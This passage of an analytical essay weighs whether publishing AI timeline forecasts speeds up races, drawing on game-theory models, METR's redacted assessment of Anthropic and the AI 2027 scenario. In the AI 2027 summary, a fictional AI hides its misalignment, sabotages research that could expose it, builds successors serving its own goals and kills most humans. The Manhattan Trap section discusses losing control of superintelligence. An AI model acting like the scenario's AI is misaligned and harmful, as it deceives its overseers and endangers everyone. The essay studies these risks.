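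The result depends on the assumption behind the follower's −10, that the rival will deploy now and with the same chance of catastrophe. If neither deployed, both would get 0 and be better off. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first normally survives, so a more destructive war does deter attack. Tan's model describes a race that has already begun, but Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players can still choose whether to start. In that model, a severe enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. A forecast that AI is close and dangerous may therefore give governments a reason to hold back if they read it before committing themselves, but it may not afterwards.

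In Tan's model, the chance of a well-behaved AGI, π, rises with the number of years of safety research, τ, according to π = 1 − exp(−λτ). If λ is 0.1 a year, ten years of research give a 63% chance and three years give 26%. With D = 20 and I = 1, players deploy at an expected loss when V is between about 1.6 and 13 in the ten-year case, and between about 4 and 61 in the three-year case. With less research time, players need a somewhat larger prize before they race, but racing is a mistake over a much wider range of prizes. A forecast has this effect only if people respond by deploying sooner. If AGI was going to arrive in three years anyway, the forecast does not reduce the time for research.

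Concern about safety can give a developer a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of building a well-behaved AGI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. With I = 1 and D = 20, the developer would rather lead even if AGI were worth nothing, because its expected payoff is −11 if it leads and −12 if it follows. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and it grows with D. If each developer thinks it is the safer one, a forecast that alarms both could make both go faster, even if neither wants to dominate anyone.

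### What a short forecast would change

Most of these models concern what competitors know about each other's capabilities, not about when AI will arrive. A timeline forecast gives everyone the same information about arrival dates and may include nothing about who is ahead, so the models' results on public and private information do not show that such forecasts are information hazards. Most of the models also assume a race, so they support the claim that racing is dangerous (part of premise 4) better than the claim that a forecast would start a race. Applying them to forecasts requires working out which quantities in the models a short forecast would change.

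A prize is worth more today if it is expected sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a prize of 100 is worth 24 today if it is 15 years away and 75 if it is three years away. A forecast that shortened the wait this much would triple what a contender should be willing to pay to win. But it would also bring the possible disaster closer, so that would weigh more today too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, multiplying every payoff by three leaves each team's choice of safety unchanged. A closer prize is therefore a reason to enter the race and spend more on it, but not in itself a reason to take less care. It weakens the case for safety only when the forecast leaves other payoffs unchanged, such as the profits from today's products in Han and colleagues' model.

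Knowing when transformative AI will arrive also doesn't help much in predicting whether the winner could dominate everyone else. That depends on how fast AI improves near the end of the race and how quickly others can copy it. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years, but thinks it will then spread gradually through many economies, has little reason to expect a decisive strategic advantage. They would have much more reason if they expected it to arrive in 15 years and then improve explosively within a few months in one laboratory.

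Enmity would probably rise, though none of the models includes what determines it. If AI is two years away, the likely winner is a rival that already exists and that people may already fear, whereas if it is 20 years away, nobody knows who will win or who will be governing the winning country. With a lead of 0.2, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%. Enmity could also fall if the forecast persuaded rivals that they faced a common danger, or if they agreed to share the benefits. The share may have to be large, since in Tan's first example the follower would need about 48% of the prize before the players would wait as long as a planner who counted both players' losses.

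The prospect of AI arriving soon attracts newcomers, but they need time to recruit staff and build data centres, so the number of serious contenders could rise or fall. Forethought and LintzA both expect fewer contenders if AI comes soon. By the logic of the table above, a smaller field is safer. But a government that cannot win may try to stop the race by force. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets uncertain information about a weaker state's weapons programme. In the model, the estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. This is one of the few formal results that concern dates, and it suggests that a short forecast could be dangerous even if it persuaded nobody to join the race.

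A short forecast would also imply that the laggard has less time to catch up, which may lead the leader to take more care over safety. A one-year lead may decide the race if the finish is 18 months away, but it matters little if the finish is ten years away. In the first model, this corresponds to a higher Δ. With enmity of 0.8, an increase in Δ from 0.1 to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety from about 0.13 to 0.5. Tan similarly expects a leader to slow down if monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time. The benefit disappears if the contenders are only weeks apart, or if the laggard would do anything to avoid losing. Tan warns that a laggard who learns that the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

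Other work on laggards suggests that enmity is the deciding factor. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Stafford and colleagues, in which a wider gap between the competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

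Experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind do not always ease off. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

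The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely than others. The researchers then looked for patterns they had not specified in advance, so these findings need replication. An opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by 80–90%. Players who were behind also chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another). All players faced the same uncertain finish, so the experiment did not test the effect of a forecast. But if Fernández Domingos and Han are right that rivals' behaviour matters more than the level of risk, a forecast may do most of its harm by making one contender visibly cut corners, which others then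 copy.

Finally, a short forecast reduces the time left to negotiate. The models omit this time, although the remedies drawn from them depend on it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams to lower enmity or the number of competitors. States need years to agree on inspections and learn to rely on them. A deadline might persuade governments to start talks they would otherwise have postponed, but if AI is two years away, even prompt talks may finish too late.

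### The Manhattan Trap

The strongest reply to premise 3 starts from the same beliefs that are supposed to cause a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American crash programme to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. The paper argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating, for three reasons.

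The first danger is war. If superintelligence could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they might win the race. But if they did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Such a large project is probably impossible to hide. And if its rivals thought they might win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

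Even a state that escaped war might lose control of what it built. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene. A sudden leap also gives researchers the least time to develop methods of control. A system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power can also defeat those of the state that built it. Finally, the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

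Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, where each number is what the first state gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Here each side does best by doing the same as the other, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even very imperfect verification can be enough. The threshold depends on how much mutual restraint is worth. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50%.

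Tan's model conflicts with this less than it seems to. Suppose that both players get 0 if neither deploys AGI. In the first example above, a player who deploys alone gets −6, so each prefers to wait if the other will wait and to deploy if the other will deploy, which makes the game a trust dilemma. The game is a trust dilemma throughout Tan's suicide region, because that region covers the cases where deploying alone means an expected loss but following is even worse. If V were 30 instead of 10, a lone deployer would gain 4 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Whether restraint can last therefore depends on how governments rate the prize and the danger, and two governments with the same forecast may disagree about both.

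A short forecast could make mutual restraint more attractive, and reduce the trust it requires, if it convinces governments that racing is dangerous. But it may also make restraint harder by leading each government to expect the other to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and, if it holds back, a 20% chance that China will build one. A government concerned only with its own survival would race at those odds, but would hold back if it put the chance of China building one at 5%. A forecast that raised that estimate from 5% to 20% would therefore start a race even if no other belief changed.

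Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states could see. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. Their argument is also about what rational states should do, whereas premise 3 is about what people will do. The leader of a superintelligence project may not object to the concentration of power, since the leader would hold it. A company may care about its investors more than about the risk of war. Officials who trust their own engineers may accept that superintelligence is close and decisive without accepting that they could lose control of it. They would then hold only the beliefs that make racing attractive, so the trap would not deter them.

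## The case for keeping parts of a forecast private

Forecasts of transformative AI usually include the argument and data behind the predicted date. Hearing that transformative AI is close may lead people to neglect safety or join a race, and the argument and data may help a developer build it sooner. Some researchers would therefore publish the date but keep some of the argument and data private.

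### What a forecast contains

A detailed forecast has four parts:

- The date, or the probability distribution over dates.
- The reasons, which explain how AI will get there, for example by training larger models on more data.
- The measurements, meaning the benchmark scores, growth rates and spending figures from which the forecaster extrapolates.
- The bottlenecks, meaning whatever might hold progress up, such as a shortage of chips, and how soon each might matter.

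A forecast date may lead a laboratory to hurry without showing it how to make progress. The reasoning behind the date might show it how, if that reasoning points to a method the laboratory has neglected, and the measurements show how well the method works. A good list of bottlenecks is close to a list of research priorities. Bostrom's 2011 catalogue of information hazards classes very specific material, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, as a data hazard. A date is mainly an attention hazard, but a laboratory's internal measurements could be a data hazard.

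In 2021 a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, recalled pressure not to write a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, on the grounds that a real conversation about the subject would bring AI sooner. In the online discussion that followed, one participant distinguished between giving a timeline and giving the reasons for it. The participant thought it harmless to say that timelines are short, but potentially harmful to say that they are short because a particular method works, especially if the method is obscure, or if it is well known but widely doubted and the author has new evidence for it. The participant made an exception for famous people, because a prominent AI researcher or politician who announced that a focused project could build AGI today might help to start an international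 sprint without explaining any method.

Another participant suspected that talk of short timelines had already influenced research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. The participant thought this research then encouraged OpenAI to build much bigger models. This was one insider's impression, and the same person still thought public discussion did more good than harm.

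Forecasters can reveal the route to AGI only if they know it, and few do. If an outsider can find the route, the laboratories may be about to find it anyway. But obvious ideas can go untried for a surprisingly long time. A third participant thought in about 2014 that software for altering images would probably work on music too, and knew of no paper that tried it until 2018. Publishing the idea might have saved someone four years, or it might have gone unnoticed.

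One proposed rule would count an idea as hazardous only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper, works on real systems at scale, is not already common knowledge and has no use for safety. Few timeline forecasts would meet all these conditions. A critic replied that the rule would miss the most important ideas, because a piece of a future breakthrough may do nothing impressive until the other pieces exist. The critic preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers would publish the idea before transformative AI arrives. If they would, a safety researcher can often wait for them to publish it.

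### Secrecy by default

MIRI applied this kind of caution to its own work. It announced in its *2018 update* (2018) that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as the policy for its research overall. The research aimed at "deconfusion", or learning to think clearly about questions that nobody yet knows how to pose properly. MIRI was concerned that a clearer understanding of how minds work might help people build them as well as control them. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without first worrying about whether they would be safe to publish.

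Under secrecy by default, people have to justify publishing rather than withholding. The policy covered research results rather than dates, but the reasons behind a forecast can be research results too. If a forecaster's date is early because of an unpublished insight, the policy would keep the insight private and leave open whether to publish the date.

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* separately considers the effects of openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, and thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good in the long term too. He worries that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could leave competing developers closer together when advanced AI arrives, with less room for safety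 methods that cause delay or limit performance.

Publishing a timeline forecast most resembles openness about capabilities, since the forecast states what someone expects future systems to do. Bostrom is least sure about this kind of openness. Source code directly helps a rival catch up, but news of what a system can do helps only if the rival can work out how to match it or tries harder as a result. Bostrom also favours partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

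### The unilateralist's curse

A forecaster who keeps information private may not be the only one who has it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem this creates. Even when everyone in a group means well, if each member can take an action alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

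Suppose several forecasters have the same list of bottlenecks, and publishing it would do harm, with a value of −1. Each forecaster estimates the value of publishing, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A lone forecaster would publish by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one publishes is 58% with five forecasters and 82% with ten.

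If the five forecasters agreed to publish only when a majority was in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 3%. If they could not consult each other, each could require a higher estimated benefit, above 0.8, before publishing. The group's chance of a mistake would then be roughly that of one forecaster.

When any one forecaster can block publication, the curse makes the group more likely to withhold a forecast it should publish. If publishing had a value of +1 and each of the five had a veto, the chance that at least one would wrongly veto it would also be 58%. The argument therefore shows that groups make more mistakes when any one member can decide, not that publishing is harmful. The example also exaggerates the problem if forecasters make the same errors, as people who read the same posts and use the same data often do. If their errors were identical, five forecasters would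 be no more likely to publish by mistake than one.

Dates are the hardest part of a forecast to keep private, because dozens of people publish them and withholding one person's dates changes little. A laboratory's internal measurements are much easier to keep private, since nobody outside the laboratory has them.

### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it could publish

The main recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, which estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. It mostly measures current progress but also considers the next 12 months. It led many people to shorten their timelines, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

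METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

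| Subject | What METR published | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Key intermediate measures of progress |
| Causes | Mostly AI, at a guess about 80%; not faster growth in training computing power | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Bottlenecks | No evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, though METR is not confident of this | Details of the bottlenecks |
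| Future | A significant risk of even faster acceleration | Forecasts for a future model |

The most detailed public evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The conclusion that the pace of progress has about doubled therefore depends partly on evidence that readers cannot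 see.

METR reported Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information which could accelerate other AI developers, but did not endorse the redactions. It warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

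### Whether rivals already know

Withholding information slows rivals only if they lack it, and they had most of the headline already. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In July, Thomas Kwa had shown how much an outsider could infer from a single number. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied that coding agents were making individual researchers more than twice as productive. A company does not speed up as much as its individual researchers do, but a competitor could hardly have missed the general point. OpenAI has a public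 goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Even so, the report surprised people. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Information can be public for months before people take it seriously, so a report that repeats it can still be an attention hazard.

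The case for withholding the technical details is stronger. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so the answer was not obvious even to specialists with unusual access, and a rival might well learn something from the details. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The evidence as a whole is therefore a poor guide for a competitor, though a single efficient training method could help one a lot even if it did not understand the rest.

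These redactions do much less to prevent a race. A government considering a crash programme does not need Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress. It is more likely to act because it believes AI now speeds up AI development and no obvious obstacle lies ahead. METR published both conclusions. Keeping methods private can stop rivals from copying them, but premise 3 is about what people do once they believe AI is close.

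### Whether outsiders can check the forecast

Outsiders need measurements to judge a forecast date. Suppose a milestone requires as much progress as the old rate would produce in four years. It would arrive in two years at twice that rate, about three years at 1.3 times, and 16 months at 3 times. METR said those rates would not surprise it, and readers cannot use the redacted evidence to narrow the range.

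The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. If AI caused most of it, better models may speed up the development of still better ones. If Anthropic sped up because it hired more good researchers, progress could slow again when hiring does. METR's guess of 80% points to the first explanation, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Readers have to trust how METR weighed these accounts.

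A redacted report can still answer questions that outsiders cannot. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, found a large jump in capability but could not tell whether unusually high computing power explained it. If it did, progress might soon return to a slower pace. The analysis's figure for the computing power used to train Mythos was speculative, based on Anthropic's overall supply. METR, which had internal data, was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the wider acceleration. A forecaster who trusts METR can use that conclusion without seeing the figures behind it.

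That trust has some basis. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026), METR used non-public material and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. But the November assessment shows how much an evaluator depends on the company that gives it access. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A second evaluator with the same access would help, and so would a reader to whom a company could not refuse access. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

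### Whether the party that withholds also profits

MIRI had no product to protect in 2018, so its stated reasons for secrecy are fairly easy to believe, although secrecy also shielded its work from outside criticism. Anthropic's motives are harder to separate because McCandlish gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason, and the two justify many of the same redactions. A method that would help a rival go faster is also one Anthropic would rather keep for itself. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The report still included the news that its models were improving twice as fast, which investors would probably welcome.

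The two motives can be separated when the withheld information would not help a rival build anything. An earlier case that comes close is Anthropic's risk report in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR also read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

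The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But learning that the figure was 1.97 could not have helped a competitor build a better model, so the fear of handing out a roadmap does not explain the omission. The softer wording also made Anthropic look further from the threshold for accelerated progress in its own safety policy. Companies often simplify public reports, so this doesn't prove a bad motive, but it shows why the developer should not be the only judge of what is too dangerous to publish.

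OpenAI has since accepted a limit on what it can withhold. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that will assess its models, says that OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could still ask to remove a result because it was valuable, though Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which describes these terms, adds that OpenAI later published data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text. A company worried about helping its rivals might have kept this measurement of underlying progress private.

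## The case for publishing forecasts

AI companies can judge their own progress from models they have not released, so they lose little when an outsider keeps a forecast private. Legislators, voters and safety researchers outside the companies lose much more, because published forecasts are most of the evidence they have. Supporters of openness argue that these people cannot prepare for something they do not expect, or correct reasoning they have not seen.

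### What secrecy costs

In 2019 an online essay started a long argument among AI safety researchers. It criticised an organisation that held that AGI was probably less than 20 years away, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of the author called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it. The author thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than lying, but had motives for choosing early dates.

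Some forecasters have a financial motive. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of a rival also attracts funding. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build intelligent machines, frightened American companies and the US Defense Department into starting their own programmes. The project missed most of its ambitious goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government support. Publishing the reasons for a forecast lets sceptics look for signs that such motives influenced it, even though the motives remain.

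The author's doubts about AGI within 20 years look much weaker now than they did in 2019. But if the secret reasons were good, the essay illustrates a drawback of keeping them secret, because its well-informed author took the silence as a sign of bad faith and stayed unconvinced.

A reply to the essay listed four harms of having no good public discussion of timelines. Safety researchers are more likely to misjudge when AI will arrive and so choose less relevant work. They waste effort because each has to work out the arguments, and whom to trust, from scratch. The field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers. It also becomes harder to build common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A government that receives a private warning cannot tell whether its rivals have received the same one, so it has less reason to expect them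 to agree to limits.

The reply added that the more likely a forecast is to be wrong, the less a rival can learn from it. This reasonably answers the worry about giving away technical secrets, but not the worry about an arms race, because a mistaken forecast can alarm a government as easily as a correct one.

Defenders of secrecy pointed out that someone who knows why a subject is dangerous may be unable to explain the danger without adding to it. Others then can't tell whether that person is being honest. The essay suggested showing the evidence to a third person whom both sides trust. METR later played roughly this role at Anthropic.

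Keeping reasons secret can also provoke the imitation that secrecy is supposed to prevent. One defender of secrecy used the Space Shuttle to show that a strategy can reveal technical facts. In this account, the United States justified the Shuttle with savings that did not add up. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy. But there was no secret use to reveal, and a fuller explanation of the American reasoning might have saved the Soviet Union the expense.

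Preparation does not require a confident forecast. The same defender noted that a 5% chance of Lyme disease is reason enough to act, because treatment works much less well if it starts late. A 10% chance of AGI arriving within three years could reasonably lead a government to begin planning, but only if someone has told the government that the chance is not close to zero.

### What AI 2027 forecast, and why its authors published it

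*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most widely read attempt to give such a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time. Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

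The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In early 2026, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. In mid-2026, China nationalises its AI research and starts sending most of its new chips to a single site. China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, which tightens the race. For the rest of the year, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and by December the company has superintelligence.

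By then OpenBrain's staff have found signs that their AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. It appears to be sabotaging research that might expose it. An employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings:

- In the "race" ending, which the authors thought more likely, the committee carries on. The AI designs successors that serve its own goals, and robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to create a joint AI, not realising that both countries' systems are misaligned. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.
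- In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer way of building AI. The American systems turn out to be aligned, and the two countries make a similar deal, although a small group may end up with enormous power.

Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that nobody had written a realistic scenario that ran all the way to superintelligence. He thought a concrete story would give critics something definite to disagree with, and that more people would finish it than would finish an abstract argument. The team also learned from writing the scenario. They tried for a while to write a happy ending in which alignment took more than two or three months to solve, but they could not make the international politics believable.

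The authors presented the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, though some critics charge that such a story could help bring about what it describes. They knew that most of the details would be wrong. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops. They included the details anyway because vague claims are hard to score, and they wanted people to be able to check years later who had been right. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios and bets to sceptics. Diego Basch, for example, bet $100 that no AI would reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. That milestone is slightly harder to reach than the Automated Coder.

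AI 2027 came with a model that set out the reasoning behind its dates. The model's two versions gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a later median of 2030 because he thought the model might have left something out.

### The authors' own dates

The title *AI 2027* refers to the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive, though their median forecasts were later. Many readers took it to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past forecasts. The figures below are the dates by which each author gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

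| When he made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as work on the scenario began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The most likely year can come before the median because many things could delay AI and few could bring it much closer. The team's examples were a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. If these are independent and each has a 30% chance, a story about the most likely course of events includes none of them, even though there is a 66% chance that at least one occurs.

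When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his predicted date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project said the newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from the new one, and that some had attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years. In 2026 both men moved their dates earlier, in April and then slightly in August.

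In August, Lifland and colleagues, who put AI's progress at about three-quarters of the pace in their story, also checked its other predictions. They had correctly predicted the automation of coding in early 2026. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects and make buying computing power a high priority, but as far as they could tell it had done neither. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown at all on the survey measure they had chosen, although they thought AI seemed more prominent than a year earlier. This is some evidence against the view that forecasts alert the public, since attention fell short of their prediction even though AI advanced nearly as fast as they had expected.

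### Who read it, and what they did with it

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, and team members spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Members of Congress also discussed AGI at a House hearing in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values, and that Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. The timing does not show that the scenario prompted either of them.

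Lifland told Filan that the response to the scenario was larger than he had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his forecast. He thought many readers had correctly concluded that AGI could come soon, and that people who entered AI safety because of it had a clearer idea of the danger than they might have gained elsewhere. But he was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario. A few people wrote alternative scenarios, though most were less interesting than the team had hoped.

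Readers improved the model. Peter Johnson noticed that it relied heavily on the assumption that AI's time horizon would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Under this assumption, the starting point hardly mattered, and the model would predict AGI within a few years even from a system with almost no ability. The team replied that nobody should apply the trend to such systems, but admitted that they should have made the assumption's influence clearer. A critic who writes as titotal found further faults and received $500 from the team. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

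This is good evidence that errors in unpublished reasoning go uncorrected, since the model's creators had missed these errors and outsiders found them within months. It is weaker evidence that publishing makes the forecast dates more accurate, because the corrections moved Lifland's forecast later and evidence from 2026 then moved it earlier again.

Publication also lets outsiders challenge the companies. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability at only about 6%, but gives the company some credit for making a prediction. It asks for a more precise definition and for predictions of what should happen before then. With those, readers could find out sooner whether the company's view of AI was going wrong.

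### Whether better dates change decisions

Forecasts could be harmless and still have little value. In 2022 a policy researcher at OpenAI argued that work on timelines had already done most of the good it could. Surveys, books and statements by leading scientists had shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and slightly better evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade anyone who still doubted it. The researcher also argued that policymaking does not need a consensus.

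The researcher also doubted that advance knowledge helps much. Staff at OpenAI had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, and they were right. They still had to examine each system when it arrived, coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the earlier predictions. Better forecasts would have made only some of this easier. The most useful measures are worth taking whether AGI is ten or thirty years away. They include assessing the risks of new systems, getting capable people into government and starting serious regulation.

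A leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues similarly in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if small changes in the forecast decide whether it works. The essay grants that a good estimate can help persuade people, and gives *AI 2027* as an example.

Some decisions do depend on dates, however. One reply to the OpenAI researcher gave the example of projects large enough to use up a whole movement's funds, such as paying to keep a preferred laboratory at the cutting edge. If AGI is twice as likely to arrive in the next ten years, a project that helps only in that case is worth twice as much, which can determine whether a funder should pay for it. The researcher agreed that large funding decisions were an exception. Dates also matter outside AI, because a technology that takes 30 years to have any effect loses more than half its value if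 there is an even chance that AGI will transform the world within 20.

Google DeepMind's choice of safety methods that it could put in place quickly is one case in which work on timelines led people to change their plans sensibly. The choice depended on AGI being plausible by 2030, and knowing only that AGI might come this century would not have been enough to justify it.

The objection is also weaker now that forecast dates have moved. The researcher accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away rather than a hundred, but thought that more reasonable disagreements made little difference to what people should do. In 2022 those disagreements were mostly about decades. Forecasters now disagree about whether AI research will be automated next year or much later, and many laws, treaties and training programmes could be ready by the later date but not the earlier one.

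If forecasts hardly affect what safety researchers do, they may hardly affect what developers do either, which would weaken the case for secrecy. Anyone arguing that publishing is a mistake would need a reason to think that developers and governments respond to forecasts more strongly than the people trying to restrain them do.

### A break-even calculation

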